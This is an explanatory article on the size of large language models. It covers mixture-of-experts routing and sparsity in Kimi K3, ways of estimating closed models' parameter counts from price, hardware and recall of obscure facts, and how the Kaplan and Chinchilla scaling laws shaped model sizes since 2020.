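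Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2 had a year earlier. However, it activates 104 billion parameters per token, fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion and less than a fifth as many as PaLM. The record totals since 2022 therefore reflect greater sparsity rather than more active parameters.

### Has anyone released a larger model since?

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active, according to the company's announcement on 3 August (Alibaba, 2026). The weights that its Qwen team published on 12 August have the same two numbers in their name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Some articles, including *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* from the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), instead credit Qwen 3.8 with 3.5 trillion parameters, which would make it larger than Kimi K3.

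Publication decisions also affect the trend. Alibaba's largest open-weight model had 397 billion parameters in February 2026, and its largest open-weight model in August was six times that size. Part of that increase came from a policy change, since Alibaba had previously kept the weights of its largest "Max" models private.

Kimi K3 was still the largest open-weight model in early December 2026. Mistral Large 4, from October, is much smaller. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 GPUs, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The closest in size is M4, which the Chinese company MiniMax says has 2.74 trillion parameters, 2% fewer than Kimi K3. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reported its release on 4 December. M4 has 66 billion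 active parameters, giving it a sparsity of about 42, compared with 27 for Kimi K3.

### Statements about unpublished models

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has given sizes for several models without releasing their weights. In June 2026 he announced that xAI had finished training a 1.5-trillion-parameter model called V9-Medium. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) puts its predecessor, then in public use, at about 500 billion parameters. V9 became the basis of Grok 4.5, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

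In July Musk said that Grok 4.6 would have 2 trillion parameters, outperform the 1.5-trillion-parameter model in every respect, and run at nearly the same speed. *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Ifeng, also reports his guess that Grok 4.6 might surpass Kimi K3.

In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said that xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) notes that xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but by December had not released it or announced its final size or number of active parameters.

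Musk's figures imply that xAI's models shrank and then grew again, from about 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4 to 500 billion for a later model in public use, then to 1.5 trillion and 2 trillion. xAI may have moved to smaller models because they were cheaper to run, but without published weights, nobody outside the company can check the figures.

Chinese developers have announced plans on a similar scale. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2026 that the company would train a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Jakarta Post's *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026). A company press release, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), gives that range for the future Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series. DeepSeek was training a model with about 2 trillion parameters that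 month and planned to train one with 8 trillion, 虎嗅网 reported, while ByteDance was training one that might have as many as 10 trillion. Even 10 trillion would be a tenth of the lowest brain-scale figure.

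## How large are today's biggest models, and which of their parameters count?

Kimi K3 uses less than 4% of its parameters on any one token. It has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses about 40% fewer per token. The trend in model size therefore depends on whether we count all parameters or only those used per token.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither count for their best models, which are closed, so anyone putting them on a trend line has to estimate their sizes. Published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 range from 1.5 trillion to 9.7 trillion parameters.

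### How Kimi K3 routes a token

Kimi K3 has 93 layers. Each performs attention and then passes the result to ordinary artificial neurons. In one layer, every token uses all the neurons. In each of the other 92, the neurons belong to 896 routed experts, of which each token uses 16, and two shared experts, which every token uses.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-MoE K3*, describe the calculation in detail, because they wrote software that runs these layers faster on Nvidia chips. A token reaches the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers. The layer then works as follows:

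1. The router multiplies the 7,168 numbers by a grid of weights to get one score for each of the 896 experts, and converts every score to a value between 0 and 1.
2. It adds a separate correction to each expert's score and selects the 16 experts with the highest results. Developers generally use such corrections to spread tokens more evenly among the experts.
3. It takes the 16 uncorrected scores and divides each by their sum, which gives 16 weights that add up to 1.
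4. Another grid of weights compresses the token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and each selected expert processes the compressed list.
5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by that expert's weight, adds up the results, rescales them and expands them back to 7,168 numbers.
6. The layer adds the output of the two shared experts, which work on the original, uncompressed list.

Leaving out the compression and the shared experts, this is the standard formula for a mixture-of-experts layer, which *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) writes as

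MoE(*x*) = *G*₁(*x*) × *E*₁(*x*) + *G*₂(*x*) × *E*₂(*x*) + … + *G*ₙ(*x*) × *E*ₙ(*x*).

Here *x* is the token's list of numbers, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *G*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight the router gives that output. The weight is zero for every expert the router did not select, so the computer can skip those experts.

Suppose a layer had only four experts, with scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and used two per token. The router would select the first and third. Their weights would be 0.8 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.57 and 0.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.43, and the other two experts would not run.

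The router in each layer selects experts again for every token, so a longer text uses many more experts than a single token does. If the selections were random, 256 tokens, or about 190 words, would be enough to use 99% of the experts in a layer. Real selections are not random, so reaching 99% may take more tokens, but an expert that is idle for one token is still used for others.

### Why the total can grow while the work per token stays the same

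Each routed expert in Kimi K3 has three grids of weights, which connect the 3,584 compressed numbers with 3,072 neurons:

3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million parameters.

Multiplying by 896 experts and 92 layers gives 2.72 trillion, or about 97% of the model. The same arithmetic works for the other parts whose dimensions Kimi and Li, Wang and colleagues give. Subtracting those parts from the 104 billion active parameters leaves what attention and the rest of the model use:

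| Part of Kimi K3 | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,723 billion | 49 billion |
| Shared experts | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Routers, compression and expansion | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Attention and everything else | 38 billion | 38 billion |
| Whole model | about 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

More than half of the active parameters are thus outside the routed experts, and ignoring them can lead to a large error. Before Kimi released the weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, which is 16/896 of 2.8 trillion and less than half of the true figure.

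If Kimi K3 had twice as many routed experts, 1,792 per layer, and still selected 16, its total would rise to about 5.5 trillion parameters. The active count would rise by only 0.6 billion, which the router would need to score the additional experts. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) notes that the router is the only active part that grows with the number of experts. It makes up a larger share of the active parameters in small models. In some of the image generators in that study, a router for 1,024 experts added 43% to the other active parameters, compared with about 0.6% in Kimi K3.

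The Korean language model A.X K2 has 256 routed experts, up from 192 in the previous version, but both versions have 33 billion active parameters, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Based on the dimensions in the report, the 64 extra experts account for roughly 170 billion of the new model's 688 billion parameters.

Kimi K3 could in theory reach 100 trillion parameters by adding experts. It would need about 33,000 experts per layer, and each token would use about 125 billion parameters, only a fifth more than now. But each expert would learn from only about 0.05% of the training tokens, compared with 1.8% in the real model. Shazeer and colleagues' 2017 experiments also suggest that adding experts eventually stops helping. The larger model would also need about 36 times as much memory.

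### Two trends since 2020

Greater sparsity has let total and active parameter counts move in different directions. The figures for Grok-1, an open-weight model from xAI, in the table below come from Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker*.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1 |
| Grok-1 | Mar 2024 | 314 billion | 79 billion | 4 |
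| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |

Between Grok-1 and Kimi K3, the total parameter count grew ninefold, while the number of parameters used per token grew by about a third. None of these mixture-of-experts models uses as many parameters per token as GPT-3, although the dense models PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B use more.

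Active parameter counts have started to rise again. Kimi K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2. Its sparsity is slightly lower, so extra sparsity does not explain its larger total. Qwen3.8-Max is similar, with 95 billion active parameters.

The record totals also come from a few developers. Kimi says its models were the largest open ones for nine of the twelve months before K3's launch. Other companies continue to release smaller flagships. Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (Raschka, *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, October 2026 entry).

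### Estimating a closed model's size from its price and speed

The usual way to estimate the size of a closed model starts from its price and how fast it produces text. Researchers call this "inference economics" ("inference" means running a trained model). Epoch AI has used it on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Price contains information about size because each active parameter takes part in two operations per token. Suppose that a chip can do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, achieves 60% of that in practice and costs $3.30 an hour to rent. A dollar then buys about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Claude Mythos 5, which would pay for

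$10 × (3.3 × 10¹⁸) ÷ 10⁶ tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³ operations per token.

At two operations per parameter, that is about 16 trillion active parameters. But this assumes Anthropic spends the whole price on computing. If computing accounts for 10% of the price, the model has 1.6 trillion active parameters, and at 5% it has 0.8 trillion. Because the profit margin is unknown, the price gives only an upper limit on the number of active parameters.

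Speed provides a second clue to a model's size. Chips have to read parameters from memory to produce each new token, so on the same hardware a larger model usually produces text more slowly. But outsiders seldom know how many chips share the work. A developer may also store each parameter in 16, 8 or 4 bits, which changes the amount of data to read by up to a factor of four. Chips can also process many users' requests together, reading the parameters once for all of them.

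Even if we knew a model's active parameter count exactly, its total would still be uncertain. A model with 1.6 trillion active parameters would have about 13 trillion in total if its sparsity were 8, and 43 trillion if its sparsity were 27, like Kimi K3's.

One guess about the total size of Claude Mythos 5 is based on hardware instead. It assumes that Anthropic had enough chips in late 2025 to use about 10²⁷ FLOP for training. A compute-optimal model trained with that much compute might have 1.3 trillion active parameters. The guess also assumes that the model should fit in a single rack of 72 GB300 chips, which has about 21 terabytes of memory. If half the memory holds the parameters, at one byte each, and the other half holds the data for users' requests, the rack has room for about 10 trillion parameters.

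This figure of 10 trillion is a guess, since Anthropic has confirmed none of the assumptions behind it. Storing each parameter in half a byte would double the number that fits in the rack. Anthropic could also split the model across several racks, or use a smaller model than one rack allows. Guesses based on hardware vary widely for other models too. For OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, they range from 300 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

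### Estimating size from obscure facts

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, proposed inferring a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, a method that does not depend on hardware or prices. Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, published the first version of the paper in April and later revised it.

A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem it has never seen, but it can give the year a particular university opened only if it stored that fact during training. Since each parameter can store only a few bits, a model that recalls more facts needs more parameters.

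Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. An easy question is what the capital of Portugal is. Harder ones include when National Pingtung University of Education was founded and what a little-known computer scientist works on. Six "landmark" models, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, set the boundaries between the tiers. For example, third-tier questions are those that the third landmark answers correctly and the second does not. No landmark correctly answers the seventh-tier questions.

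To relate scores to sizes, the revised version uses 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Every tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 percentage points to the score. The line that Li fitted is approximately

score (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

Solving this for the number of parameters gives an estimate for a closed model. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the base-10 logarithm of its parameter count in billions is estimated at (82.6 − 24.2) ÷ 15.9 ≈ 3.67, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters.

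The line fits the open-weight models well, with an R² of 0.91, meaning that differences in size account for 91% of the variance in scores. Li also removed each model in turn, fitted the line to the rest and used it to predict the missing model's size. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of models and within a factor of three for 86%. Some errors were much larger. The method estimated about 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model, and only 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

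The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so its upper end is about ten times its lower end. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of five percentage points in the score changes the estimate by a factor of two. A perfect score would correspond to only about 60 trillion parameters, so the current test could not measure the size of a brain-scale model.

Li used obscure facts because ordinary tests of ability are poor guides to a model's size. Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month as developers improved their methods, so a high score may mean that a model is newer rather than larger. On Li's questions, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error.

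### Total or active parameters?

Li's results also suggest that total parameters matter more than active ones. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the revised study, total parameters predicted scores with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for active parameters. This makes sense if a model's facts are spread across all of its experts, including those that are inactive for a given token.

Benjamin and Lawrence, who checked the first version of the study, warn that the comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, and such a narrow range makes a high R² hard to achieve. In the first version, the typical error was only about 13% larger for estimates from active parameters than for estimates from total parameters. Even so, they found other evidence for the same conclusion. A mixture of experts with 600 billion total parameters recalled facts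 like a dense model with 600 billion parameters rather than one with 37 billion.

The total parameter count is the better choice for a comparison with the brain, because a brain's synapse count also includes synapses that are inactive at any given moment. The total also predicts how much a model can remember, which is the main reason for counting connections.

Abilities other than factual recall may depend more on active parameters, which determine how much computation a model does on each token. The largest Switch Transformer did worse on SQuAD than a smaller version that did more computation per token. A developer could also raise the total by adding experts that contribute almost nothing. The total is a fair measure of size, but two models with the same total may differ greatly in ability.

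### Why the first estimates were unreliable

The first version of Li's study attracted attention because it estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5.3 trillion. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran the study's code and described two serious problems.

The larger problem was that the code replaced negative tier averages with zero, although according to Li's paper they remained negative. The first version gave one point for a correct answer, none for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative average in a difficult tier.

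This replacement mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more often when they do not know the answer. The average score rose from about −0.39 to about 0.05 for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, but only from 0.51 to 0.57 for models with more than 500 billion. This made the line relating score to size much flatter, so an extra 0.1 in a model's score implied 4.8 times as many parameters, compared with 2.3 times on the corrected line. Since the best closed models scored higher than any open-weight model, the flatter line greatly increased their estimated sizes.

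Benjamin and Lawrence also identified 131 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer on file, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, who often shared a name with someone else. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

After correcting both problems, they obtained about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. They did not present these as the models' true sizes, because they thought such a large change showed that the estimates depended too heavily on the choice of method. Removing the zero minimum also widened the 90% interval from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7.

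Li accepted the criticism and replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. Li also listed the estimates from different scoring rules and sets of open-weight models, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 6.4 to 40.8 trillion for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest".

### The revised estimates

The revised version gives no penalty for wrong answers, so the dispute about negative averages no longer arises. It also leaves out 89 faulty questions and reports an interval for every model:

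| Model | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |

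The estimate for Grok 4 is compatible with Musk's figure of about 3 trillion. The interval for GPT-5.5 only just includes Benjamin and Lawrence's 1.5 trillion. It also includes the original 9.7 trillion, so the revision did not establish which figure was closer to the true count.

Refusals make cautious models appear smaller than they are, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that does not know. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes this decline to more frequent refusals rather than to shrinking models, and treats such estimates as lower limits.

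There is also little evidence about whether the line holds for large models. Very few of the open-weight models used to fit it have 1 trillion parameters or more, and the largest has 1.6 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times the size of that model, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the stated interval. Adding Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to the sample could extend the line to 2.8 trillion.

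The relationship could also change as training methods change. One commenter on Benjamin and Lawrence's article suggested that developers may stop training models on very obscure facts because these have little commercial value. Future models would then recall fewer facts than their size allows, and the method would underestimate their parameter counts.

### Uncertainty at the recent end of the trend

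The choice of count and the uncertainty about closed models both affect how far the largest networks are from brain scale. Each row below starts from a different figure for a 2026 model:

| Starting point | Parameters | Doublings to 100 trillion | Doublings to 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, active | 104 billion | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.5, lower end of interval | 1.5 trillion | 6.1 | 9.4 |
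| Kimi K3, total | 2.8 trillion | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5, central estimate | 4.7 trillion | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5, hardware-based guess | 10 trillion | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.5, upper end of interval | 15.1 trillion | 2.7 | 6.0 |

The interval for GPT-5.5 alone spans 3.3 doublings, as much as the range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. Kimi K3's parameter count is known exactly, but nobody outside the closed laboratories can tell whether it is the largest model in use or a quarter the size of the largest.

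Adding more closed models to a trend line would not necessarily make it more accurate. Averaging reduces independent errors, but a single scoring rule affects every estimate from the same test. In Li's results, removing the minimum of zero under the original penalty lowered the estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by factors of 4.6, 1.9 and 6.4, respectively. A trend line through such estimates could look smooth and still end several times too high or too low.

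## Why did the largest models stop growing after 2021, and why did growth resume?

The largest Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, and no open-weight model exceeded that until Kimi K3 in July 2026. Growth between the two averaged about 11% a year. In April, before Kimi K3, Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported that, by the research firm Omdia's count, the parameters of frontier models had increased by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021.

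Developers still had enough computing power after 2021, but they used it to train models on more data instead of making them larger. They did this first because researchers found that the large models of 2020 and 2021 had been trained on too little data for their size, and later because smaller models were cheaper to offer to the public.

### The first rule: put most new compute into parameters

Researchers measure how well a language model predicts the next token by its loss, which is lower for better predictions. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell predictably as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute. With enough data, doubling the parameters reduced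 the loss by about 5%.

They then worked out how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Larger models learned more from each token, so the lowest loss came from training a very large model and stopping long before it had learned all it could. If *N* is the best number of parameters and *C* is the training compute,

*N* grows in proportion to *C*^0.73.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that ten times as much compute called for about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data, and suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." The paper also noted that this rule could not hold forever, because it would eventually predict a lower loss than so little data would allow. It estimated that the rule would fail at or before about 1 trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

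Developers followed this advice closely. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher (2021) has 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters and trained on only 270 billion tokens.

### The second rule: increase parameters and data equally

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine different levels and varied the model size at each level. The loss first fell as models got larger, then rose because the largest models used up the compute before being trained on enough data. The lowest point on each loss curve gave the best model size for that amount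 of compute.

They also fitted an equation to all their results:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β.

*D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the experiments. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. With compute fixed, a larger model reduces the second term but increases the third.

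This equation and two other methods gave exponents of 0.46 to 0.50 in place of Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. The best size thus grows roughly as the square root of compute, and so does the best amount of data. The ratio between them stays at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting *D* = 20*N* into the usual approximation for training compute gives a formula for the best size:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D* = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

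*N* = √(*C* / 120).

GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model. The formula gives

*N* = √(3.14 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters,

so GPT-3 was about 3.4 times too large for its compute. A 51-billion-parameter model would have trained on about 1 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. The last column below applies the same formula to other dense models:

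| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 145 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 70 billion |
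| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 560 billion |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 77 billion |

The pause lasted for years because, under the formula, a dense model of 530 billion parameters is the best choice only with about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 39 times the compute used to train Megatron-Turing NLG. Meta used roughly that much for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Until then, a developer who accepted the new rule could keep increasing compute and still have no reason to train a dense model larger than those of 2021.

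Even after the pause, the new rule implies slower growth in parameter counts. A thousandfold increase in compute requires 155 times as many parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' rule but only 32 times as many under Hoffmann and colleagues'.

### Testing the rule with Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for the compute used to train Gopher would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a model with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data.

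Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, it averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Running Chinchilla also took about a quarter as much computation per token as running Gopher.

This tested the prediction directly, but it compared only two large models. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high levels of compute, so even their own rule may recommend models that are too large.

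### Why the rules differed, and how well the second has held up

Much of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out those that represent the vocabulary, which are a negligible share of a large model but a substantial share of a very small one. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) removed the vocabulary parameters from Hoffmann and colleagues' equation and applied it to models as small as those in the 2020 study. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 in that study.

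Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the problem by experiment. They first imitated the 2020 study and obtained exponents of 0.84 and 0.86 on two datasets, near the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before making an adjustment. They then corrected the method step by step:

- Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which the 2020 study had left out, lowered the exponent to about 0.70.
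- Shortening the warmup, an early phase of training in which the algorithm makes smaller adjustments, lowered it to 0.60. The original warmup was so long that small models needed extra data just to get through it.
- Choosing suitable training settings for each size of model brought it to between 0.50 and 0.52.

Porian and colleagues found that little of the difference came from another cause Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, the schedule on which the training algorithm makes its adjustments smaller towards the end of training.

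The 2022 study also had an error in its fitted equation, which implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although the study's other two methods pointed to 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the equation to data recovered from a published chart and got an exponent of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20. One of the 2022 study's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the 2022 study's parameter counts differed by up to 15% from those given by a standard formula, but the ratio remained near 20 whichever counts it used.

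The best ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain for today's largest training runs. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) showed that increasing size and data together reduces loss by more than the 2022 equation allows. When fitted to the same experiments, its improved equation and the 2022 one give best ratios that differ by a factor of up to 100 at the largest scales. For training compute *C* and *r* tokens per parameter, the best size is √(*C* / 6*r*), so a hundredfold error in the ratio would mean a tenfold error in the size. The ratio also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best number of bytes of text per parameter is more stable than the best number of tokens.

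The evidence that the compute-optimal parameter count grows with the square root of compute is stronger than the evidence for the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found the same square-root growth in a separate collection of models.

### Why companies chose even smaller models

Hoffmann and colleagues' rule minimises the cost of training a model. A company with millions of users also has to pay for running it, at two operations per active parameter per token, so over the model's lifetime

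total compute = 6*ND* + 2*NU*,

where *U* is the number of tokens it processes for users. If *U* is large, it pays to train a smaller model on more data than the rule recommends. Researchers call this overtraining. It makes training more expensive for the quality achieved, but every later use of the model is cheaper.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes et al., 2024) gives the example of a company that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens for users. A 7-billion-parameter model can match that quality if it trains for longer. The smaller model saves 2 × (6 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²² FLOP in use. The extra training takes about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP, so the net saving is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total. The exact percentage is doubtful because it relies on the faulty 2022 fit, but the saving in use does not depend on that fit.

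Meta had already made this argument for its first Llama models. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that a version with 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. Later models were overtrained much more. Llama 3 8B trained on nearly 100 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla. According to *ÜberWeb* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is 4,500 per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that training tokens per active parameter have grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022.

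Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models, one of them on 10,000 tokens per parameter, to look for a point at which extra data stops helping. They found none, although the gains became steadily smaller.

Companies also used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The simplest way is to have the large model write training text for the small one. Distillation complicates records of model sizes, because a company may use a very large model to train a smaller one and sell only the smaller one. The largest model on sale may then be much smaller than the largest in existence.

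### Erdil's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

By late 2024 the best closed models also seemed to have shrunk. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested in April 2023 that the race for more parameters resembled the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end.

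In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, compared newer models with GPT-4, which was widely reported, but not confirmed, to have 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil used prices and speeds to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, possibly wrong by a factor of two, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion by then.

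Open-weight models provided firmer evidence. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of tests.

Besides distillation, the change of rule and the demand for AI products, Erdil gave two newer reasons for the decline. "Reasoning" models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, perhaps ten tokens for each one the user sees, so a company gains more from making every token cheap and fast. Developers were also using models to generate training data, which let them spend more compute on each training token without making the final model larger.

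Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. The switch to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule could happen only once, and demand would probably not jump again as sharply as it had after GPT-4. Better chips would also make larger models affordable. Erdil gave two probabilities:

- an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4;
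- a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared.

Erdil also considered a version of GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to about 100 trillion parameters, the bottom of the brain-scale range. Chips available in 2024 could probably have run it at about $3,000 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. At that price, it would cost nearly as much as hiring a person for the same work. Erdil guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would do better by using more computation for reasoning, but called this speculation.

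### How the predictions turned out

Erdil was right that the decline would end. Kimi K2 reached 1 trillion parameters in July 2025, and Kimi K3 passed GPT-4's reported size a year later. xAI had already passed that size by early 2025 if Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4 is correct.

The 80% prediction is harder to judge because it was about closed models. Li's central estimates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are above GPT-4's reported size, but the interval for GPT-5 is so wide that the model could as easily be smaller than GPT-4 as larger.

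The 60% prediction covers a period ending in 2028. Tenfold growth from about 2 trillion parameters would mean a model with about 20 trillion, twice the largest size that xAI or Alibaba has announced plans for.

Erdil's conclusion has held up better than one of the reasons for it, because demand did not settle down after 2024. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes revenue at the leading AI companies growing three- or fourfold a year in 2026. By the reasoning that explained the decline in model size, such growth should have kept models small.

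### Why growth resumed

High demand stopped keeping total sizes down mainly because of sparsity, which lets a mixture-of-experts model grow without using much more computation per token. Kimi K2 has five times as many parameters as Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o, but it uses only 32 billion of them per token. It was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter, which would be heavy overtraining for a dense model, but only 15.5 per total parameter.

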